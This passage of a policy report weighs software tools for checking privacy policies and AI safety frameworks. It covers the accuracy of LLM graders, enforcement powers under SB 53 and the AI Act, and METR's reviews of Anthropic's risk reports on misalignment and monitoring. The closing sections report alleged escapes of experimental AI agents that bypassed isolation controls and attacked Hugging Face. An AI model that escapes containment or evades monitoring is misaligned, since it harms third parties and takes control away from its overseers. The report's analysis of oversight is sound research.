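The revision probably caused most of the increase, since policies on EU websites barely changed over the same six weeks. This assumes that Swiss and EU websites would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and two snapshots are too few to test that. A local event in the same weeks, such as a court case, could also have contributed. The true effect may be larger than the estimate, because the August snapshot includes companies that prepared early and the October snapshot misses those that acted late.

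The study does not show whether companies changed how they treated personal data. The model recorded whether a policy mentioned the right to erasure, but nobody tested whether the company honored deletion requests.

### Policies assembled from a questionnaire

Many small companies use generators to create their privacy policies. A company answers questions about its website or app, and the generator assembles a policy from ready-made clauses. In October 2023, 18.2% of the policies on Swiss websites without an EU ranking named a generator as their source. The real share is probably higher, because this figure excludes policies that were made with a generator but didn't acknowledge it.

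Across all the websites, 68.7% of the policies from generators mentioned the right to complain, compared with 53.7% of the others. Policies from generators were also 13 percentage points more likely to mention data portability, but 7.5 points less likely to mention automated decision-making, possibly because small websites use it less.

These differences do not prove that generators improve policies, because owners who use one may care more about the law or have newer policies. The pattern holds among both popular and less popular websites, so popularity alone cannot explain it. Results also vary greatly between generators.

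| Source of the policy | Policies | Mention the right to complain | Average for all seven disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwissAnwalt | 657 | 46.1% | 57.4% |
| Datenschutzpartner | 337 | 99.7% | 84.0% |
| PrivacyBee | 222 | 99.5% | 92.1% |
| eRecht24 | 156 | 5.8% | 45.0% |
| DGD | 121 | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| No acknowledged generator | 12,313 | 53.7% | 67.3% |

SwissAnwalt's form added people's rights to a policy only if users ticked a box. Of eRecht24's policies, 92.3% contained the same old paragraph, which lists several rights but omits the rights to data portability and to complain. The company's own checklist had included both since at least 2022, but most of its users had apparently never updated their policies.

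A generator can therefore change many policies at once. Among Swiss websites without an EU ranking, the share of policies supplied by Datenschutzpartner and PrivacyBee rose from 2.3% in August to 5.1% in October. If those policies would otherwise have resembled the rest, this growth accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase in policies that mention the right to complain.

*Is It a Trap?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of Android apps, found more problems. It tested ten policy generators on three invented apps in 2022 and compared the results with 46,472 real policies. It estimates that up to 20.1% of the real policies came from these generators. Only 6.6% contained a generator's name, web address or other identifying phrase. The rest of the estimate relies on similar wording, which could also come from a developer copying another app's policy.

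The most popular of the ten, App Privacy Policy Generator, was free, required no account and asked only four or five multiple-choice questions. The researchers used it to write a policy for an invented app that collected every kind of data on their list. The policy met three of the eight GDPR requirements they checked and mentioned none of seven basic data rights. Six less popular generators met all eight requirements. Pan and colleagues conclude that developers prefer an easy generator to a correct one.

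They also used PoliGraph to look for contradictions and found 26 in 200 policies from generators, compared with 15 in 200 others. When PoliGraph's developers checked its flags, most were wrong, so this difference is weak evidence. Still, one example shows how templates can produce contradictions. A general section said the company sold personal information under a certain condition, while the section for Californians said it had sold none in the past year.

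Generators can also improve quickly. In May 2020, four of them each met three to five of 18 requirements of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which had taken effect that January. By January 2021, they each met 15 or 16. These figures describe newly generated policies, but a developer who had used the same generator a year earlier might still have the old text online.

### Two decades of longer policies

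Privacy policies were growing longer well before language models could be used to analyze them. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than a million archived policies from over 130,000 websites. The median length rose about 74%, from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. Between 2000 and 2019, the median reading level rose from 11.9 to 13.2 years of schooling. The GDPR prompted the largest wave of changes in the decade, and policies that used its vocabulary in early 2018 had typically grown much more than others.

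*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) studied 56,416 policies from 1996 to 2021, mostly from popular websites. Their average length roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. On a readability scale where text scoring below 30 suits university graduates, the average fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021. Length and difficulty increased most when new privacy laws took effect.

Wagner concludes that recent laws have not substantially improved privacy and have instead produced "more bloated" policies that describe increasingly invasive practices. The evidence that policies have grown longer is strong, but the policy texts are not enough to support the conclusion about privacy. If more policies mention location data, companies may be collecting more of it, or they may be disclosing collection that was already happening.

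Amos and colleagues compared policies with other researchers' measurements of websites, which provides some evidence about what websites actually do. They found that policies consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies and third parties, even as they grew longer. The phrases "may include" and "may collect" also became much more common, so some of the added text committed companies to very little. According to Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode*, the policies of companies that offer language models follow the same pattern.

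### Writing policies for a language model to read

Some researchers have proposed that the law require privacy policies to describe everything in full, even if this makes them less concise, because a language model can find the relevant parts for each reader. Most critics of long policies want them shortened instead. The researchers tested GPT on policies in a new format designed for this purpose. It performed relatively well, and they took this as support for changing the law.

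The proposal addresses a conflict in the GDPR, which requires a policy to be both complete and concise. A customer who wants to know who receives her location could ask a model instead of searching 20 pages. Full detail would also help authorities. If a policy must name every recipient, an inspector can compare an app's recorded traffic with that list, whereas an inspector can test almost nothing against a statement like "We share data with partners."

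However, if the list of recipients leaves out an advertising network, the customer receives a clear and confident answer that is wrong.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), introduced in 2001, let websites publish their policies in a standard code that a program on the user's computer could compare with the user's preferences. Few websites adopted it, since no law required them to. Wagner notes that many P3P policies contained errors that companies seldom corrected, and that nothing ensured that the code matched the written policy or the website's actual practices. A legal duty could solve the adoption problem, but accuracy would still depend on someone checking the policies. More detailed policies also give companies more statements to update whenever they change a supplier.

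Companies might also word their policies to influence the model's answers. Researchers testing a model want it to find the right answer, but a company may prefer one that reassures customers. The company could try different wordings on a popular model and publish the one that produces the most favourable summary, without writing anything false. For example, it could put a reassuring general statement where the model tends to quote it and scatter the exceptions across other sections. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask people to draft policies intended to mislead the model, then check how often it still answered correctly.

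Companies could use the same tactic on checklists. As Nenadic and colleagues acknowledge, the Swiss study's questions test only whether a policy mentions an item. If an authority published such questions and ranked companies by the results, companies could raise their scores by adding seven short sentences to their policies.

Relying on a model to read policies for users raises further problems, which *Assessing Privacy Policies with AI* (2024) groups under technical feasibility, ethics and compatibility with the law. For instance, it is unclear who would be responsible if a customer agreed to something because the model overlooked an exception.

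### Telling better documents from better conduct

A more complete policy has some value even if the company changes nothing else, because people can learn about rights they already had. But to find out whether a disclosure law also changes how companies handle data, researchers need to measure conduct separately, before and after the law takes effect.

If an app sends location data to an advertising network without disclosing it, the developer can remove the mismatch by adding the network to the policy or by no longer sending the data. Software that compares apps with policies would count both as improvements, although only the second changes what happens to users' data. A fall in mismatches therefore does not show that companies collect or share less. To show that, researchers would also have to report how many apps sent location data in each period.

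To test whether a change in the law affects how companies honor privacy rights, researchers could send the same requests before and after the change and record how many companies comply and how quickly. Samarin and colleagues' requests to app developers show that outsiders can do this. South Korea's rising policy scores don't show whether companies comply with more requests, and neither do the 1,406 reports of violations that the Swiss authority received by January 2025. The number of reports depends on how many people notice a problem and complain, and a new law may make both more likely.

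An authority could also run an experiment by telling a random half of the companies in a sector that it will check their policies for five listed items, and telling the rest nothing. Months later, it would check both groups for those five items and for five others that the law also requires. If the notified companies improved only on the listed items, they probably revised their policies to match the checklist. The authority would then send deletion requests to both groups and record their traffic to see whether the notice had changed their data practices as well as their policies.

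## What the accuracy results imply for reading AI safety frameworks

Researchers automated the reading of privacy policies because there were far too many for people to read, but there are few safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the twelve companies that had published one, and their frameworks total a little more than 100 pages. At five minutes a page, an official could read them all in a day or two.

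Judging the relevant passages in a framework takes much longer than finding them. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored every framework on 65 criteria and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain the 780 scores, or about 130 words per score. Software that only found the relevant passages would have saved them little of that work.

Having so few documents also makes software hard to test. CompAI, the tool for checking investment funds' policies, was tested on 334 omissions. If twelve frameworks contained seven omissions between them, a tool that misses one omission in ten would have a 48% chance of finding all seven, and one that misses three in ten would still have an 8% chance. Anyone who uses all twelve frameworks to adjust a prompt has no new ones left to test it on, and older versions are a poor substitute because they share much of their text with the current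 ones.

An authority could partly get around this by deleting everything about one item from a real framework and checking whether the tool flags the item as missing. With 30 items and 12 frameworks, this would give up to 360 test cases. These omissions would be easier to detect than real ones, though, because a company with little to say about a topic often writes something vague instead of nothing.

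### Finding the relevant passages

The older privacy tools relied on repeated examples and wording. Polisis, for example, covered only labels with more than 20 examples in its corpus. Many companies also copy their privacy policies from templates, so the same sentences recur. Safety frameworks offer few examples and little shared wording. Even their titles differ: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The evaluation organisation METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the documents share components but each is unique, and some differ substantially.

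Model cards are no more uniform. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Rules that match particular words or headings would therefore transfer badly.

The results for language models are more relevant because these models need no training examples. On privacy policies, they were good at marking names and short phrases but worse at marking purposes and legal grounds, which companies describe in whole sentences. Safety frameworks consist mostly of such descriptions. A developer may take a paragraph to define a dangerous capability and put the safeguards for it in a table several pages later. A model should usually find the right paragraph, but it will have more trouble marking the words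 that state the commitment.

More direct evidence comes from the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI companies disclose about their models and practices. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gathered information from the public documents of six companies that submitted no report. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 independently searched the same kinds of sources.

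For the average company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that people had found on 8. It did best on topics such as usage policies, where the information is scattered over many web pages. On training data and computing power, it found almost nothing extra and missed information on up to eight indicators per company. Wan and colleagues think this is because those topics require reading a few documents in depth. Safety frameworks require the same kind of reading, so the agent would probably have done worse on them than it did overall.

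The human team mostly erred by overlooking things, while the agent both overlooked things and returned irrelevant material that looked relevant. Telling this material apart from relevant material often took deep expertise, so the agent did not reduce the need for experts.

### Checking 12 developers for 30 items

The seven plain facts in California's transparency report are the closest match to privacy completeness checks. Tools should do about as well on these as they did on companies' names and contact details. Conditional duties should also cause less trouble than they did under the GDPR, because an official who needs a fact about one of a dozen developers can ask for it.

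For the frameworks themselves, imagine that an authority has divided the legally required topics into 30 items and checks 12 developers for each. That makes 360 decisions. The tool finds 90% of omissions, about the same as CompAI, and wrongly flags 5% of the items that are present. Its precision is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of items that are missing, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows the expected results for two values of p.

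| | 10% of items missing | 2% of items missing |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 36 | 7.2 |
| Correct flags | 32.4 | 6.5 |
| False flags | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| Omissions without a flag | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

Precision is lower in the second column only because omissions are rarer. There, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 65%.

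The 2% case is probably closer to what an authority would see, because companies now write documents with the law in mind. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic had published a compliance framework in December 2025. A company that writes a document to match a legal list will rarely leave out a whole topic.

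Stricter checklists produce more omissions. Seven of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. If half the items on a checklist were missing, the same tool would have a precision of 95%. But SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a company can fail many of them without breaking any law.

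Even 24 flags, 18 of them false, would not take long to check, but someone would have to search the whole framework to confirm each omission, because the tool cannot quote a passage that isn't there. If the flags fell at random in the 2% case, only one or two of the twelve frameworks would have none, so the official would still have to go through nearly all of them. A tool that cleared one document in eight would save an enormous amount of reading with a million apps, but with twelve frameworks it saves perhaps an hour or two.

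It might work better to have the model instead quote the best passage it can find for each of the 360 items. An official could then judge whether each passage is relevant and detailed enough, and search the documents only where the model found nothing convincing.

### How consistently people grade frameworks

California's law mostly requires developers to describe their approach to a topic. Most of the privacy tools did not assess whether a description was sufficient, so their accuracy figures are of little help here. But there have been several attempts to grade AI companies' disclosures directly.

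*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, such as credibility, robustness and transparency, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Graders would grade a framework from A to F on each criterion. An authority could collect the grades through a survey of experts, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again) or an audit with access to confidential information.

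Alaga and colleagues graded only invented frameworks, to illustrate their method. They expected different graders to give inconsistent scores, because the criteria are abstract and the middle grades are hard to tell apart. A C means the company's effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes", and a D means it is not commensurate with them. Alaga and colleagues suggested reporting how much the grades vary as well as the averages.

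The SaferAI study used narrower criteria, each with a checklist, and a scale from 0% to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the four areas, and another scored the fourth. Two other researchers reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

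Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can challenge any of them, but they did not publish how often the researchers initially disagreed. They acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might differ on, for instance, whether a company addressed a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). They assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could score well for promising an outside audit even if it then hired an incompetent auditor.

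The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The institute published the averages but kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed.

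Some of these grades do not depend on a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− although neither had published one, and the Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. A tool that reads only frameworks could not reproduce these grades.

Rankings differ too. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, while the *AI Safety Index* put Google DeepMind slightly ahead, even though it used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Both gaps are small, and the companies had revised their frameworks between the two ratings. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but it also covered other safety practices, such as published research.

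Of these efforts, only the Transparency Index measured agreement. Two team members independently decided whether to give each of 13 companies a point on each of 100 indicators, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. If each awarded between 30% and 40% of the points, kappa would be about 0.75 to 0.78, similar to the law students' agreement on the main categories of OPP-115.

| Rating | Who scored | Scale | Published agreement |
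|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues (2024) | Nobody yet | A to F on 7 criteria | None |
| Stelling and colleagues (2025) | One researcher per area, two reviewers | 0–100% on 65 criteria | None |
| Wan and colleagues (2025) | Two researchers, independently | Point or no point on 100 indicators | 89.4% |
| Future of Life Institute (2026) | Panel of seven experts | A+ to F in 6 areas | None |

The index's questions are much narrower than "is this framework credible?", which probably explains much of the agreement. For 2025, the team made several of them stricter. Under one indicator, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. It must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Agreement rose from 85.3% to 89.4% between the two editions, but the stricter wording may not be the reason, because more than half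 the indicators were new.

The same reader's broad judgement of the same document can change over time. Williams and Freund, both specialists in the field, write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they first reacted rather negatively to the 2026 version of Anthropic's framework but became more positive as they studied it more closely. An overall grade from either of them would have depended on when they gave it.

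### Language models as graders

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) is the closest test of whether language models can judge if AI documentation satisfies a legal requirement. Marino, Hunter and colleagues found almost no real technical documentation written for the EU's AI Act, so they had a language model write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring. They instructed the model to make each system either comply with one article of the Act or fall short of it in a specified way. Three readers with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

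The readers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from two readers, one consistently strict and one consistently lenient, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. One reader gave an excerpt about credit scoring a 1, while the other two who rated it gave it a 5.

The best language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the readers' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa with the median was 0.863. This is higher than the readers' agreement with one another, but it doesn't show that the model rated the excerpts better than the readers did. Taking the median removes much of the effect of an unusually strict or lenient reader, and this version of kappa barely penalises differences of one point. The difference between a 2 and a 3 may matter most to an authority that has to choose between "complies" and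 "doesn't comply".

Some models were much too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the median and only 1.7% below it, so an authority using it would have overlooked many problems. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but all their other measures got worse. The excerpts were also short and contained planted faults. A real framework is longer, and a lawyer has to notice a weakness before rating it.

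Models have agreed less with experts on looser questions. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five language models compare government and other policy documents on AI. The models rated the similarity of two documents from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics. Three AI safety researchers rated two pairs of documents in the same way, and their scores were mostly close to one another. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by one to two points on average, which is a lot on a six-level scale.

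This test may have made the task easier, since the models and the researchers all started from the same extracts and nobody had to find the relevant text. But it also put the technology at a disadvantage, because the five models were openly available and not the strongest on the market. The results varied considerably by model, so Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several.

*AI Transparency Atlas* uses software to search the web for each item of documentation, then has three language models vote on whether the item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3. xAI was among the top-scoring companies, at about 80%, but it tied for last place in the Transparency Index, which was scored by people, with 14 points out of 100.

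Different criteria explain at least part of this gap. A third of the Transparency Index covers the resources that go into a model, such as training data, about which xAI disclosed very little. The *Atlas* gives almost half its weight to safety tests and severe risks. But Mamirov and colleagues tested their software by running it on many kinds of models. This shows that it works on varied documents, but not that its votes match an expert's. Without comparing the two, we can't tell how much of the 80% is due to leniency.

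### "We will continually update the RSP"

California's law requires a framework to cover how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says, "We will continually update the RSP as we learn more about AI capabilities". The sentence also mentions risks, technical safety measures and experience. Suppose a framework contained nothing else on the subject.

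A completeness check would pass the promise to update the policy "as we learn more", because it mentions updates, but the promise gives no date or interval. The phrase doesn't work as a trigger either, because an AI company learns something about capabilities every week, so no outsider could show that an update was overdue. The gaps between the policy's listed versions were about 13 months, five and a half months, six weeks and nine months, and all of them are consistent with the promise. "We keep your data for as long as necessary" has the same weakness.

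Anthropic is more specific elsewhere, so the whole policy can't be judged by that sentence alone. For instance, Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which an official can check from the publication dates.

Another of Anthropic's commitments is harder to judge. According to Williams and Freund, an independent third party will review a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The policy sets a very high bar for "highly capable", requiring that the model could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in certain sensitive fields. Anthropic itself decides whether the redactions are significant. If it removed five pages and considered this insignificant, the commitment would not require a review.

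Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Companies can tighten such wording. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in practice.

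A search for "appropriate" would find many of these passages, but counting them would be as crude as counting "may" in a privacy policy. A language model can answer more useful questions about each passage, such as whether the company defines the term, who decides whether the condition is met, and what has to happen next and by when. These questions resemble the Transparency Index's narrow indicators, on which people mostly agreed. Someone with legal authority would still have to decide whether a developer may determine for itself if its condition is met. New York's words "in detail" give an official more grounds to object, but they don't settle that question.

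### Contradictions and exceptions

In ten recent privacy policies, fewer than one in five of the contradictions that language models flagged were real, and different searches mostly found different ones. Safety frameworks are unlikely to be easier to check, because they contain many conditions, and a tool that overlooks a condition will report conflicts that don't exist.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to its existing security measures, known as ASL-3, but only recommends protection against theft of model weights by state-level attackers. Software that didn't track the headings could mistake these for two contradictory promises. PolicyLint made the same kind of mistake when it ignored companies' stated purposes for collecting data.

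Earlier versions of the policy came closer to a real contradiction. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. But a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund conclude that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, but many people had apparently understood the pause as binding. A lawyer might call the footnote an ordinary exception, but an official would still want to know about it, so a flag could be useful even if the two passages were logically compatible.

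An authority can tolerate low precision when it has few documents to review. The ten privacy policies produced about 126 flags. If twelve frameworks produced as many, and each flag took 15 minutes to check, one person could finish in about four days. Missed contradictions are harder to fix, because nobody knows how many the models miss.

### The case for using software anyway

The privacy studies tested models that newer ones now outperform, so the error rates they report are probably higher than current models' would be. In *SecRespond* (2026), three newer models from different companies graded how well AI agents responded to computer break-ins. A human security expert graded a sample using the same written criteria, without seeing the models' scores. The weighted kappa between the models' scores and the expert's was 0.94, and the scores differed by at most one point on 98% of the sampled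 items. The models were slightly stricter than the expert, which is the safer way for an authority's grading to err.

However, there was only one expert, and the task was technical. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested models on judging whether questions and answers were safe. It found that they were less reliable on subjective criteria and that different models often disagreed about the same text. Better models will therefore probably help most where an authority has already turned a broad question into precise ones. They can also quote their evidence, which makes most of their mistakes easy to correct.

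The strongest argument for using software may be that frameworks keep changing. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in two and a half years, and Stelling and colleagues had to rescore some criteria because companies revised their frameworks during the study. The researchers found that some commitments had become weaker without clear explanation. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version.

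An ordinary text-comparison program would reveal that deletion without a language model or any risk of misinterpretation. It would help less with the protection against state-level attackers, which Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations. Because both versions cover the topic, a completeness check would pass them both. A language model could quote the old and new passages side by side and flag that the company no longer promises to provide this protection alone. Since a revision usually changes only part of a document, an official could check every such finding.

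Automated trackers must be pointed at the right document. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' policies, reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The only change was a different featured article on OpenAI's web page. The page had eight sentences, so the service was evidently monitoring the announcement and not the framework. ConductAtlas nevertheless wrote in its summary that the framework "now leads with" the article.

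Incident reports could come closer than safety frameworks to the conditions for which privacy researchers designed their software. They may arrive in large numbers, and they are short and answer similar questions about what happened, when and how serious it was. With a few hundred reports, an authority could have experts label a sample and measure a tool's errors properly. Twelve frameworks are too few for that. The tool could check reports for missing facts, group similar incidents and suggest which to read first. It should not decide which reports go unread, because any one of them might be serious. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so the state would also have to run the model where no outside supplier could keep the text.

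## What the enforcement record implies for AI regulators

A flag leads to action only if the law sets a clear duty that the company may have broken. The authority also needs the power to demand documents, a record of the company's conduct independent of its public statements, staff to follow up, and a penalty or court order to seek. In the FTC's pilot on children's apps, the duty and the penalty existed, but there was no recording of the apps' traffic, which could have shown whether data left the phone.

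### Duties that a developer can break

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its own framework and follow it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements by a large developer about how it manages catastrophic risk and, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, about whether it complies with its framework. A large developer that skips an outside test it promised, then claims to have done it, may therefore break the law twice.

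Legislators amended the bill to add the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the California Assembly analysis. Under that exception, proving that a statement was wrong is not enough. The attorney general may also have to show what the company knew at the time, which usually requires internal documents. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a policy that omits the retention period breaks the law regardless of what the company believed.

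The duty to follow their own frameworks also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a compliance framework for legal purposes alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. A tool that checks only the compliance framework against the law would miss the stronger promises the company makes elsewhere.

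Many claims about AI risk are also hard to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Privacy authorities have an easier job because they deal with definite facts, such as whether an app sends the phone's location to an advertising network.

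### Powers, penalties and staff

The table compares the means of enforcement in the three main AI laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement possible | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2026 |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Getting documents | General subpoena power | General subpoena power | Specific powers to demand documents and test models |
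| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the strongest formal powers. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company for answering a request with incomplete or misleading information. SB 53 contains no inspection power, so California's attorney general has to rely on the subpoenas available in any investigation.

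The penalties differ just as much. For a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion, SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million, or 3%. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis.

AI regulators can follow up more easily because they deal with few companies. MAPS flagged far more apps than any authority could investigate, whereas an official responsible for a dozen AI developers can raise every question with the company concerned. But each inquiry takes more work than one about a mobile app. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, described below, lists eight state lawyers besides the attorney general, and the state will presumably also need technical experts to interpret test logs.

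### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a cyberattack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 AI agents attacked the site for roughly two and a half days in July. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models and should have stayed inside a closed research environment.

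The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and says it is strengthening its safeguards.

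A completeness check would have passed the assurances the state describes, because they mention both containment and monitoring. The case started because of an attack on another company, which had its own evidence of what happened.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. But the state did not need an AI law to accuse a company of misleading the public. The FTC's case against Snapchat, over statements to users about location and other matters, also relied on a general ban on deceptive practices.

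SB 53's incident-reporting rules might not cover the attack. Under the enacted text, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The difference does not prove a breach of SB 53, which requires only private reports to the state, and only for certain incidents. Still, nobody could have worked out the higher number from OpenAI's public documents, even with better software.

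A power to demand documents does not guarantee useful answers. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the attorney general had served a subpoena at the end of September. The state complains that OpenAI has since supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A privacy researcher, by contrast, can install an app and find out within an afternoon what it sends.

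The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be only $400,000. It would be far larger if each user who saw a misleading statement counted as a separate violation, much as each copy of an app can under California's privacy rules. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and binding orders to change OpenAI's practices, which may matter more to a company of this size.

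### What METR could read and the public could not

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions where it could do serious harm. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm a misaligned model might attempt. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models, how it tested this monitoring, and the limitations. Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February.

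In October, METR's researchers reviewed this section using Anthropic's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

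Software with only the public text could have done some of this work. A completeness check would have confirmed that the report described the monitoring, its tests and its limitations. Comparing the report with its predecessor would have revealed the change from "very low" to "low". A good language model might even have identified some of the weak arguments. But none of these methods could have found the withheld examples or shown that they made the monitoring look worse. A marked redaction shows at most that something is missing, not whether the missing material supports the company's conclusion.

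METR's review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report, so they did not check that report against Anthropic's own records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR says Anthropic's feedback did not change any of the review's conclusions.

A separate dispute concerned how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than double. The private version also had a central estimate just below two, but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate, so it would be hard to prove false, but it left out most of the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"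 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A simple text comparison would have found the difference between the two versions in seconds if an official had been allowed to read both. Authorities would therefore gain more from unredacted documents than from a better tool for reading public ones. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from the documents it requires, so the attorney general could subpoena that material later.

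Reviews by invited outsiders are only a partial substitute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

### Organising the review

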